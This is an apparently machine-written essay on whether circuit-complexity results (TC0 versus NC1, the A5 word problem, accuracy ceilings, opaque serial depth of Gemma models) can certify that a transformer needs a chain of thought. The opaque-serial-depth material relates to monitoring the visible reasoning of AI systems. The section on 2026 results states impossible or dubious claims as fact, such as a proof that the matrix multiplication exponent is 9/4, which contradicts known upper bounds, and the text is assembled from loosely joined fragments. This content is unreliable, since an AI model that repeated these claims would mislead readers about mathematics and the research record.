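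The best-known list of tasks beyond transformers contains a smaller error. Merrill and Sabharwal include solving Ax = b among the problems that are P-complete, meaning that every problem in P reduces to them. This is true if x must have no negative entries, which makes the task a form of linear programming. Without this condition, circuits of depth proportional to (log n)² can solve the equations. The problem is still at least as hard as everything in L, so the conclusion that it lies outside TC0 holds under a different assumption, that TC0 and L differ.

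### How A5 encodes every NC1 computation

A5 appears so often in this literature because of Barrington's theorem, which converts any NC1 circuit into a list of elements of A5 whose product gives the circuit's output. The product leaves all five objects in place if the output is false, and is a fixed rearrangement of them if it is true.

Take the AND of two bits, p and q, as an example. Operation x cycles the objects in places 1, 2 and 3 by one place, and y does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. The list has four entries, in this order: x if p is true, y if q is true, the reverse of x if p is true, and the reverse of y if q is true. An entry whose bit is false does nothing. If p is false, only y and its reverse can act, and they cancel. If q is false, x and its reverse cancel in the same way. If both are true, the objects move as follows.

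| After | Order |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| x | C A B D E |
| y | C A E B D |
| x undone | A E C B D |
| y undone | A E B D C |

The objects do not return to their starting places, because x and y both move the object in place 3. The four entries together, called a commutator, move the object in place 2 to place 3, the one in place 3 to place 5 and the one in place 5 to place 2. So the product moves objects exactly when p and q are both true.

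This result is another rotation of three places, like x and y, so the construction can be repeated. To use it as an input to the next gate, the designer renames the places by putting a suitable rearrangement before the list and its reverse after it. A list that does nothing still does nothing after this change. For NOT, the designer adds the reverse of the "true" rearrangement at the end, so that true now gives no change and false gives a rotation. These additions merge with the neighbouring entries, so they don't lengthen the list. OR can be built from NOT and AND.

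Each layer of AND and OR gates makes the list of A5 elements up to four times longer, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a list of at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, elements. A circuit of depth c log₂ n becomes a list of at most n²ᶜ elements, which is polynomial in n for any constant c. Each element depends on a single input bit, so writing the list takes almost no computation. The A5 word problem is NC1-complete because every NC1 circuit can be converted in this way.

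The construction fails in a solvable group because commutators nested deeply enough always equal the identity, the element that changes nothing. In a group where order never matters, even a single commutator equals the identity. In the group of rearrangements of four objects, commutators nested three deep always do, so the construction would give the identity for a deeper circuit whatever its input. Every non-solvable group contains elements whose commutators can be nested to any depth without becoming the identity.

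The A5 word problem is easy for a machine that works in steps. As He and colleagues note, a chain of thought that writes the running product after each element solves it exactly, and each step is a single table lookup. This makes the problem a much better test than the permanent of whether a model needs written steps.

### Choosing a conjecture

NC1 lies inside L, which lies inside P. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from L and P, but the reverse does not follow. A certificate based on A5 therefore needs the strongest of these assumptions, that TC0 differs from NC1. A P-complete task would still lie outside TC0 if TC0 turned out to equal NC1 or even L, as long as P was larger.

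Horn satisfiability is a P-complete task that resembles everyday reasoning. The input is a set of rules such as "if a and b, then c", along with starting facts and forbidden combinations. A solver applies the rules until it derives nothing new, then checks for a forbidden combination. Each new fact may depend on the one before it, so a chain of deductions can be as long as the list of rules. Circuit value, which asks for the output of a given circuit on a given input, has the same structure. P-completeness concerns only the worst case, so randomly generated rules may be easy. A stronger result is known for random lists in the A5 problem.

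Iterated squaring starts from a number x and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. Starting from 3 with N = 35, the sequence is 9, 11, 16, 11. Cryptographers use this task for puzzles meant to take a set amount of time no matter how many processors the solver has. TC0 circuits can handle a few squarings. For example, squaring a 2,048-bit number eleven times amounts to multiplying 2,048 copies of it together and dividing once, and both operations are in TC0. No such shortcut is known for large t. But nobody has shown that iterated squaring is complete for NC1, L or P, so the standard conjectures don't imply that it lies outside TC0. An evaluator who used it would have to assume that directly, which is a stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ P.

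### How far the proofs reach

The best general lower bounds for threshold circuits are on the number of wires, the connections between gates. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a depth-d threshold circuit for the parity of n bits needs about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires, where c is about 2.41. At depth 10 with n = 100,000, and ignoring constant factors, this bound is 1.0017n, about 174 wires more than the n that any parity circuit needs to read its input.

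Parity is in TC0, so no bound for parity can separate TC0 from NC1. But Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate them if it held for an NC1-complete function and for every c greater than 1, at all sufficiently large depths. The table shows what such bounds would require at n = 100,000, again ignoring constant factors.

| Depth | c = 2.41 (proved for parity) | c = 1.5 | c = 1.1 |
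|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15n | 4.6n | 1,272n |
| 10 | 1.0017n | 1.22n | 85n |
| 20 | 1.0000003n | 1.003n | 5.5n |

A lower bound on wires barely above n could rule out circuits of every polynomial size, because an NC1-complete problem can be cut into smaller copies of itself. Suppose a circuit of depth D could multiply m elements of A5 with m³ wires. Used directly on a million elements, it would need 10¹⁸ wires. A designer could instead cut the list into blocks of ten, multiply each block with a circuit of 1,000 wires, and repeat the process on the 100,000 results. After six rounds, one element is left, and the total is about 1.1 × 10⁸ wires at depth 6D. If the block size is a smaller power of n, the wire count is closer to n, and the depth is greater but still constant.

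If an NC1-complete problem had TC0 circuits, it would also have TC0 circuits with very few wires, so ruling out these small circuits would rule out all of them. Allender and Koucký used this idea in 2010 to show that a lower bound of n^(1+ε) wires for evaluating Boolean formulas, with the same ε > 0 at every constant depth, would separate TC0 from NC1. Chen and Tell showed that a much smaller bound would be enough.

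The gap is wider than *TC0 wires* suggests when it describes the constant 2.41 as the only obstacle. Parity has circuits of the same form with a smaller constant in place of 2.41, so the stronger bound is false for parity. A successful proof would have to use some property of an NC1-complete function that parity lacks, and nobody has found a way to do this.

### The natural-proofs barrier

Theorists proved the limits of AC0 with two methods. One sets most of the input bits at random, which makes a small AC0 circuit almost trivial but leaves parity just as hard on the remaining bits. The other replaces each gate with a low-degree polynomial that is nearly always correct. Neither method works for circuits with majority gates. A majority gate can still depend on its remaining inputs after the others are set at random, and any polynomial that is nearly always correct for a majority gate with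 n inputs has degree at least about √n.

Razborov and Rudich gave a more general explanation in the 1990s. A typical lower-bound proof identifies a property that random functions usually have, that no function in the circuit class has, and that a computer can check efficiently from a function's full table of values. Checking for this property is therefore an efficient test that distinguishes the class's functions from random ones. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to defeat every efficient test, and Naor and Reingold found candidates that TC0 circuits can compute. If those functions are secure, no proof of the typical kind can show that a problem lies outside nonuniform TC0.

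Grewal and Kumar, in *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations*, show how much existing techniques can prove. They prove exponential lower bounds for constant-depth circuits that combine AND, OR, NOT and parity gates with gates that test whether more than k inputs are 1. The limit on k is roughly n^(1/2d) at depth d. For 100,000 bits at depth 3, that is about 7, whereas a majority gate tests whether more than 50,000 inputs are 1.

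The barrier is conditional because the security of the Naor–Reingold functions depends on assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring. An efficient attack on these functions would remove this particular obstacle, but it would not prove a lower bound.

Proving directly that transformers cannot solve a task runs into the same problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that lower bounds for transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, would imply lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits that current techniques cannot handle.

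### The conjecture after the results of 2026

Whether TC0 equals NC1 still appears to be an open question in early December 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and lower bounds for some restricted circuits, but no separation of TC0 from NC1.

The November proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that computing the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this does not transfer to ordinary circuits, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than circuits that work on individual bits. He concludes that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

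Experts disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), expects no proof within a lifetime, by people or machines, and sees no good approaches to one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, written a week earlier, expects one before long. Such a proof would show that Boolean satisfiability lies outside TC0, because TC0 is inside P, but it would not settle whether TC0 differs from NC1, so the A5 question would remain open.

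The autumn's results also weaken the argument from expert opinion. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic form of Boolean satisfiability, takes time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had based many conditional hardness results on it since 1999. OpenAI refuted it in October with a faster algorithm, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and two outside researchers then also proved it false. Neither case bears directly on threshold circuits, but a certificate that rests on what most theorists believe deserves less confidence than it did a year ago.

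A refuted conjecture may still describe practice well. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which the new satisfiability algorithm begins to do better than exhaustive search. The version with the best proven running time is itself an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 might similarly describe circuits too large for any model to contain, but it would still refute the second premise of every certificate based on A5.

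## Does the bound limit accuracy on typical inputs, or only rule out a perfect score?

If TC0 and NC1 differ, every TC0 circuit family gets the product of at least one list of A5 elements wrong at each of infinitely many lengths. But there are 60ⁿ lists of length n, and the assumption by itself guarantees only one wrong answer among them. At length 20, that would be one list in about 4 × 10³⁵, which a test would almost certainly miss. To predict a low score, an evaluator needs a result about typical inputs. Such a result exists for A5 products, but for very few other tasks.

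### Easy tests of hard tasks

The choice of test items can make a test of even the A5 word problem easy, although the problem itself stays just as hard. He and colleagues describe a test in which nearly every list has at most three elements other than the identity. A threshold circuit can find these elements by counting how many non-identity elements come before each one, then look up their product in a table with 60³ = 216,000 entries. The circuit's depth is the same for every list length n. If all but a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the test lists have this form, the circuit errs on at most about one list in a million at length 20.

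Trained transformers show the same gap. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in a network have a path between them. If TC0 and L differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for all networks. Each training network had 20 nodes, and each possible link was present with probability 0.08. The models nearly always got every pair right on new networks of this kind, but almost never on networks made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate groups of ten fully linked nodes.

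Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut in which the model predicts a path between two nodes if both have many links. A lack of layers does not explain the failure, because they prove that two layers of a simplified transformer can handle paths of up to 3² = 9 links, the number in a chain of ten nodes. An evaluator who tested only random networks would have seen near-perfect accuracy on a task that, if the standard conjecture holds, lies outside TC0.

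### The accuracy ceiling

To describe typical performance, He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of depth at most d and size at most nˢ can reach on inputs from a given distribution. The evaluator has to fix d and s before choosing n, because a large enough circuit can be a lookup table for all inputs of any single length. For lists of ten A5 elements, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries, which fits within a size limit of n¹⁸. At length 20, the same limit is about 3 × 10²³ gates, but the table needs about 4 × 10³⁵ entries.

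For a given model, d and s come from the circuit that simulates its forward pass, so the ceiling applies whatever the weights are. It also applies to a fixed number of passes in a row. Choosing answers at random doesn't raise the ceiling, because a randomised circuit's accuracy is an average over its possible random bits, and some fixed choice of bits does at least as well as that average.

An inherently serial task only has to defeat every shallow circuit family on some input. For the other two kinds of serial task, the ceiling gives exact definitions:

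- A task is average-case serial if there is one constant ε > 0 such that, for every d and s, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε once n is large enough.
- It is maximally serial if, for every d, s and k, the ceiling exceeds the accuracy of guessing by at most n⁻ᵏ once n is large enough.

Assuming a version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, the A5 word problem is maximally serial when each element of the list is chosen uniformly at random from the group's 60 elements. The accuracy ceiling is then 1/60 plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. He and colleagues derive this from a cryptographic theorem that Miles and Viola (2014) proved in *Shielding circuits with groups* to protect a hardware circuit against an attacker who can observe some simple function of the signals on its wires.

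### From random lists to every list

The proof shows that any circuit that does noticeably better than guessing on random lists could be turned into one that solves every list. Suppose a circuit C is right on 90 per cent of random lists, and someone wants the product of one particular list, g₁, …, gₙ, on which C may always fail. They choose n + 1 random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. A list of three elements becomes

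h₀⁻¹g₁h₁, h₁⁻¹g₂h₂, h₂⁻¹g₃h₃.

Multiplying these in order cancels h₁ with h₁⁻¹ and h₂ with h₂⁻¹, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂g₃)h₃. Multiplying that by h₀ on the left and h₃⁻¹ on the right gives the original product.

The new list is random, whatever the original was. For any fixed h₀, each choice of h₁, …, hₙ produces a different list. There are 60ⁿ choices and 60ⁿ lists, so every list is equally likely. C is therefore right on the new list with probability 90 per cent, even if it always fails on the original. This technique is called a random self-reduction, and Miles and Viola credit it to Kilian's 1988 work.

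Repeating the procedure with fresh random elements and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare. For a list of 64 elements, about 520 repetitions bring the chance of a wrong result below 60⁻⁶⁴. There are 60⁶⁴ such lists, so on average the random elements give a wrong result for fewer than one list. Some choice of the random elements must therefore work for every list, and a designer can build it into the circuit as constants.

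The new circuit has 520 copies of C side by side, plus a few layers to disguise the list and count the votes. The number of copies grows in proportion to n, so if C has constant depth and polynomial size, the new circuit does too. It would solve every instance of the A5 word problem, which contradicts the assumption that no such circuits exist.

### Circuits barely better than guessing

Voting can fail when C is rarely right. For example, C might give the correct product on 2 per cent of lists but be off by the same group element on 60 per cent. The disguise spreads that error evenly over at most 20 wrong answers, so each appears at least 3 per cent of the time, more often than the correct product. He and colleagues handle this case by comparing patterns of errors.

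Because h₀ is random, the errors follow the same distribution for every original list. The new circuit stores this distribution as a table of 60 frequencies, one for each group element by which the recovered answer can differ from the correct product. It runs C on many disguised copies of the list, tallies the recovered answers, and picks whichever of the 60 possible products makes the tally fit the table best.

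A wrong product could fit as well as the right one only if the table looked almost the same after every error was multiplied by some element u other than the identity. In A5 this would make the whole table flat:

1. The disguise spreads each error evenly over its conjugates, which are the same rearrangement with the places relabelled.
2. If multiplying by u leaves the table almost unchanged, multiplying by any conjugate of u must do so too.
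3. Every element of A5 is a product of a few conjugates of u and its inverse, so all 60 entries must be nearly equal.

If the table is flat, the correct answer has frequency 1/60, so C would be no better than guessing. If C's accuracy exceeds 1/60 by n⁻ᵏ, a number of copies proportional to n²ᵏ⁺¹ is enough to identify the right product. That number is polynomial for any fixed k, so any excess of the accuracy ceiling over 1/60 must be smaller than n⁻ᵏ for every fixed k.

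Under Miles and Viola's original theorem, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a TC0 circuit with a short output behaves almost identically on random lists and on lists with any one fixed product. A good predictor of the product would violate this, because if it beat guessing by δ, its probability of naming at least one element would be at least δ higher on lists with that product than on random lists.

The theorem also covers questions about only part of the product, because the circuit's output is almost independent of the product. If a test asks only where the first of the five objects ends up, the ceiling on accuracy is one in five.

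### What the proof assumes

The proof of the ceiling assumes that the A5 word problem lies outside nonuniform TC0, which is a stronger assumption than that uniform TC0 differs from NC1. It needs the stronger assumption because its circuit contains constants (the random elements and the table of errors) that may follow no simple rule from one input length to the next. For the same reason, the uniform bounds on transformers do not strengthen the result. However, the ceiling holds even if an evaluator picks the best prompt, or the best weights, separately for each input length.

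The usual conjecture is also only that every circuit family fails at infinitely many input lengths, so it limits accuracy only at infinitely many lengths. To limit accuracy at all large lengths, He and colleagues assume that every family fails at every sufficiently large length.

This second assumption is only slightly stronger. A circuit for lists of length n also solves every shorter list, since one can pad the list with the identity. A family that succeeded at every power of two, for example, would therefore yield circuits for all lengths and refute the usual conjecture. The two assumptions can differ only if some gaps between a family's successful lengths stretch from n to beyond n¹⁰⁰, and likewise for any other fixed power.

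The choice of test items matters more in practice. The proof applies to lists of elements drawn uniformly at random from A5. Shell-game tests usually move objects by swapping two at a time, and the disguise turns a list of swaps into a list of arbitrary rearrangements. The theorem therefore sets no limit on accuracy for random sequences of swaps, even though tracking them is just as hard in the worst case.

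### Groups with a higher ceiling

S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, contains A5, so its word problem is at least as hard as A5's in the worst case. But the accuracy ceiling for S5 is twice the accuracy of guessing. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it, and the product of a list is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd elements. A threshold circuit can count the odd elements and rule out half of the 120 candidates, so a guess among the rest is right one time in 60.

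He and colleagues prove that no shallow circuit does noticeably better, under the same assumption as for A5. Their proof for A5 fails for S5 when u is even, because products of u's conjugates are also even. The table of errors then has to be flat only within the even half and within the odd half.

In general, the more of the answer a shallow circuit can compute, the higher the ceiling. A circuit can find the part that does not depend on the order of the list by counting how often each element appears. The table compares the true ceiling with the accuracy of a circuit that computes only this part and guesses the rest. Z60 is addition modulo 60, and A4 × Z5 is a solvable group in which order matters.

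| Group | Elements | Guessing | Order-free part, then guessing | Ceiling for large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

Some trained language models use the even-or-odd shortcut. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found two mechanisms inside models trained on products of permutations. In one, the model multiplies neighbouring stretches of the list, combining them into longer stretches from layer to layer. In the other, it first works out whether the product is even or odd, then finds the rest by a similar layered method. Which mechanism a model learned varied from run to run. On a 1,000-item S5 test, the shortcut alone would raise the expected score from about 8 correct answers to about 17, which an evaluator could mistake for a weak ability to track the objects.

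### Erasing the chain of small transformers

To test their theory, He and colleagues trained small transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch on word problems. Some of the models learned to write the running product after each element before answering. On A5, these models reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128.

The researchers then let the models write their chains but, before the models answered, replaced each chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, compared with 0.0167 for guessing. With 10,000 test lists, chance produces a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so these scores are indistinguishable from guessing.

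Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. Four-layer models first trained for 3,000 steps on chains for lists of 32 elements, which left them well short of perfect. They then trained for 1,500 steps with a reward only for a correct final answer. Afterwards, across three algorithms (GRPO, RLOO and PPO), the models scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them. An earlier attempt started from models that were already perfect, so every sample earned the same reward and the models had nothing to learn from.

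These results agree with the ceiling but are weak evidence for it, because erasing the chain also reduced accuracy to chance on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. On parity, erasing the chain reduced accuracy to about one half, although 15 of 18 models trained to answer without a chain scored at least 0.997. The models that had learned to use a chain had no other way to find the answer. A score well above 1/60 on long A5 lists would have counted against the theory, but a score of 1/60 could also result from how the models were trained.

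Models trained without a chain of thought are a better test. He and colleagues gave these models the correct running product as a target at every position, to provide as much guidance as possible. The models solved A5 lists up to a length that depended on their number of layers, and their accuracy fell to chance on longer lists.

On A4 × Z5, however, the models' accuracy stopped at 1/4 on lists of 128 elements. They computed the part of the product that doesn't depend on the order of the elements with an accuracy of at least 0.999, then guessed among the four remaining candidates. A shallow circuit for the whole product exists, but training did not produce it. Merrill and colleagues had also found earlier that their transformers needed more layers for longer lists on both A5 and A4 × Z5, although only A5 should require them.

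Training can miss even simpler solutions. When He and colleagues gave models only the final answer as a target, the models did no better than guessing on all four groups, including on addition modulo 60 with eight numbers. On S5, these models had not learned whether the product was even or odd after 120,000 steps. With targets at every position, 21 of 30 models learned this and scored close to 1/60, while most of the others scored close to 1/120. An evaluator therefore can't infer a task's accuracy ceiling from the scores at which trained models level off.

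### Why most tasks have no known ceiling

The self-reduction works because every element of a group has an inverse, so a solver can disguise a list and later remove the disguise. Most tasks have no comparable operation. The hardness proof for chess by Merrill and colleagues translates each swap of two objects into 12 moves, half of which only shuttle a piece between two squares. Games between people look nothing like this, so the proof shows that some sequences of moves are hard, but every ordinary game might still be easy.

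For some tasks, theorists have evidence that no suitable reduction exists. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes a result by Feigenbaum and Fortnow on random self-reductions that, like the one for A5, choose all their random instances before seeing any answers. They showed that an NP-complete problem, such as Boolean satisfiability, could have such a reduction only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed. This hierarchy is a series of classes above NP that theorists expect to be distinct. Bogdanov and Trevisan had earlier extended the result to a wider class of reductions, whose instances need not all come from the test distribution.

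*A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) notes that some harder problems, including certain PSPACE-complete ones, have random self-reductions. But a model probably can't solve those problems even with written steps. The negative results don't cover P-complete tasks such as Horn satisfiability, but that doesn't show that these tasks have random self-reductions.

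*Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (Miles, 2013) gives another task with a ceiling on accuracy. The input is a list of t even permutations of t objects, so the group grows with the list. If the nonuniform versions of NC1 and L differ, then for infinitely many t, no NC1 circuit can predict the first object's final position noticeably more accurately than guessing, which is right one time in t. The result also covers TC0 circuits, because NC1 contains TC0, and it would still hold if TC0 were proved equal to NC1, as long as L is larger. A model with a chain of thought can solve the task by following the object through the list, writing one position per token.

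The definition of a ceiling doesn't apply to fixed benchmarks. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, so its inputs don't keep getting longer, and a lookup table with 500 entries can answer every question. He et al. therefore treat its ceiling as unknown. Even for tasks that do have inputs of every length, Bogdanov and Trevisan describe applying average-case theory to natural problems and distributions as an outstanding open question.

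An evaluator can build a test with a known ceiling in another setting by taking random A5 lists and translating each element into a fixed piece of program code or a fixed sequence of chess moves. The translation is itself a shallow computation, so a shallow circuit that solved the translated items would also solve random A5 lists. The ceiling of 1/60 therefore applies to items made this way, but not to the programs or chess games that a model meets in ordinary use.

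## What does an asymptotic bound say about one model at one input length?

The ceiling of 1/60 on random A5 lists applies once n is large enough, and no theorem gives that threshold. A TC0 upper bound describes a network whose input grows without limit, but an evaluator tests one model with a fixed context window on lists of perhaps 20 or 100 elements.

### The order of the quantifiers

Two statements are easy to confuse:

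1. For every model, there is a length beyond which it fails.
2. At length 64, this model fails.

If the standard conjectures hold, the theory supplies the first statement, but a certificate needs the second. The first does not imply the second, because the length at which a model fails can depend on the model, and a deeper or wider model may fail only at greater lengths. The assumption that He and colleagues make about A5 has the same order of quantifiers as the first statement, because which lengths are "sufficiently large" depends on the circuit family. Merrill and Sabharwal's caveat about small inputs reflects the same gap, and they say that extending their analysis to small n would help to close it.

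At a single input length, requiring constant depth and polynomial size rules out no circuit, not even a full lookup table of A5 products. Any depth is a constant, and any number of gates is below some power of n.

A real model's storage does rule out most such tables. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table of all products of six elements would fit, at 2.8 × 10¹¹ bits, but a table for seven elements takes 1.7 × 10¹³ bits, slightly more than the model holds. If such a model were right on random lists of 20 elements, it could not be reading the answers from a plain table. But the storage limit can't certify that the model will fail, because a short rule generates the whole table and the model may contain that rule.

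### A hash function without an n

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns a message into a 256-bit value. It processes the message in 512-bit blocks, updating eight 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds for each block. Each round uses the result of the one before, so hashing a short message without writing anything down looks like a good example of a task beyond one forward pass.

But a single block always has 512 bits, so the input length n cannot grow. The task therefore has no asymptotic class, and a TC0 upper bound does not apply to it. An evaluator could extend the task to a circuit family by adding a circuit that outputs 0 for every other input length. That family would be in AC0 even if the hash ran for 64 billion rounds, because a table with 2⁵¹² rows has a constant size.

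An evaluator could introduce an n by letting the message grow to many blocks, ignoring the standard's limit of just under 2⁶⁴ bits. SHA-256 carries only 256 bits from one block to the next, so it becomes a machine with 2²⁵⁶ states. A circuit can combine the effects of neighbouring blocks in pairs, as it does with elements of A5, which places the task in NC1. But each effect is a table with 2²⁵⁶ entries, so no one could ever build the circuit. Making the 32-bit numbers wider as n grows would give another task, possibly in another class. The 512-bit function is the same in each case, so its difficulty for a given model can't depend on which extension the evaluator chooses.

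### Measuring the depth of a real model

A finite certificate would need actual numbers for the model and the task. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a number for the model in March 2026, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can carry out between two outputs that people can read. They build the chain from two kinds of gate, each of which counts as one step:

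- an associative operation on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger
- a function of one number made of smooth ("analytic") pieces, such as an exponential, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Adding k numbers takes a tree of two-number additions with log₂ k levels, rounded up. All numbers have the same fixed number of bits.

The algorithm starts at a readable token and follows every path through the network's operations, adding up the depths of the operations. Each path ends when it reaches another readable token, and the result is the largest total depth of any path. Since every written token ends a path, a model with an ordinary chain of thought has the opaque serial depth of one forward pass, however much it writes.

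Brown-Cohen and his co-authors illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron does four multiplications in parallel (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for 4 steps.
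3. The output neuron multiplies (1 step) and adds four numbers (2 steps), for 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four Google models analysed, the count covers 26 layers. In 22 of them, each position draws on a window of only 512 tokens, and each of these layers is 169 steps deep. The other four layers cover the whole prompt. Each is 151 + 2 log₂ T steps deep for a prompt of T tokens, or 181 steps at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. Converting tokens to vectors and producing the output add 48 steps, for a total of 4,490.

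| Model | Layers | Depth, by hand | Depth, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The automatic figures come from a program that reads the model's code. They are higher because the program misses simplifications, such as folding the addition of a constant into a larger sum.

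Unlike the depth of a TC0 circuit, these depths grow with prompt length, because two-input gates have to add numbers in pairs. For the 1B model, the depth rises only slightly, from 4,450 at 1,024 tokens to 4,490 at 32,768.

All the figures are upper bounds. Opaque serial depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network and whose size is polynomial in S, the number of parameters. Finding that circuit is intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the circuit that the architecture directly describes. They added the size limit to exclude lookup tables. For a single network, however, S is one number and every size is polynomial in it, so the limit excludes nothing, and the definition has the same problem as other asymptotic bounds.

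Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace this limit with a fixed maximum of 10²⁶ gates, and let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They count outputs as readable if, roughly, they are tokens that got their meaning from pre-training on human material and that the model still treats as human material. They did this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an earlier version that puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954 steps and every open chain-of-thought model at 17,000 or fewer. That version's only source on closed models is a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

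The choice of which outputs count as readable can affect the calculated depth more than anything else. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its depth as 23,571 if the information passed between rounds counts as readable and 608,016 if it does not, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model.

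### A5 in seventeen rounds

A balanced tree multiplies 131,072 elements of A5 in 17 rounds, because 131,072 = 2¹⁷. This is about as many tokens as the larger Gemma 3 models accept. The depth of each round depends on the gates:

- If AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs, a round takes two levels. One AND gate recognises each of the 3,600 possible pairs, and OR gates assemble the bits of the product. The circuit computes the negation of each bit alongside it.
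- With two-input gates, each AND over 12 bits takes 4 levels and each OR over the pairs takes up to 12, for 16 in total.
- With Google DeepMind's gates, the circuit numbers the elements from 0 to 59, computes 60a + b for each pair, and applies one function that has a constant value for each of the 3,600 results. This takes 3 levels.
- With gates for any function of two 32-bit numbers, a single gate gives the product.

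| Gates | Depth for 131,072 elements | Upper bound on depth of a model |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and majority, any number of inputs | 34 | over 800 (80-layer transformer) |
| AND and OR, two inputs | 272 | not calculated |
| Google DeepMind's gates | 51 | 11,662 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| any function of two 32-bit numbers | 17 | 1,954 (Gemma 3 1B, up to 32,768 tokens) |

Depth therefore does not rule out this task under any of these definitions, even for longer lists. With Google DeepMind's gates, doubling the list adds 3 levels to the tree, while doubling the prompt adds 20 to the bound for Gemma 3 27B.

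The first row of the table affects the TC0 certificate. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit for an 80-layer transformer is more than 800 levels deep. At two levels per round, a circuit of depth 800 could multiply 2⁴⁰⁰ elements. For 131,072 elements, it would need only about half a billion gates. Circuits of this depth can therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy at every length an evaluator could test, and the accuracy ceiling of 1/60 can apply only beyond 2⁴⁰⁰ elements. The claim that such circuits cannot solve the task is false at realistic lengths, so proving that TC0 and NC1 differ would not make the certificate valid there.

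At every practical input length, a circuit of constant depth 800 is far deeper than one of depth log₂ n, because log₂ n does not reach 800 until n reaches 2⁸⁰⁰. The asymptotic theory does not reflect this because it treats any constant as smaller than log n.

A forward pass might still be unable to multiply these lists, since a network can't freely reassign its depth to the task at hand. In an extreme example from Redwood Research, 12,200 steps of depth in the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from a normalisation procedure that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Those steps can do almost nothing else. Experiments are needed to find out how many rounds of multiplication trained layers actually perform.

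### What theorists can prove at a definite size

Excluding a task by depth requires a proof that every circuit for it is deeper than the model. A counting argument shows that tasks needing great depth exist. A formula is a circuit that uses each gate's output only once, and any circuit can be unfolded into a formula of the same depth. With two-input gates, a formula of depth D has at most 2ᴰ inputs, counting repeats. There are too few small formulas to compute more than a small fraction of the functions of n bits, so nearly every function needs a depth close to n. But this argument doesn't identify any of the hard functions, and to mark the answers, an evaluator needs one that somebody can compute.

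For functions that theorists can write down, the proved lower bounds on depth are tiny. The best known bound for formulas of AND, OR and NOT gates is for Andreev's function, which takes a table of bits and several rows of bits, computes the parity of each row, and uses the results as an address in the table. *On the Complexity of Hazard-Free Formulas* (2024) credits Tal with proving that a formula for this function needs a size of nearly n³. Its depth must then be at least about 3 log₂ n, or roughly 60 for a million bits. If formulas can use every kind of two-input gate, *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) gives the best bound as about 2 log₂ n, or 40. A bound of log₂ n, or 20, is trivial because a shallower circuit could not read all the bits.

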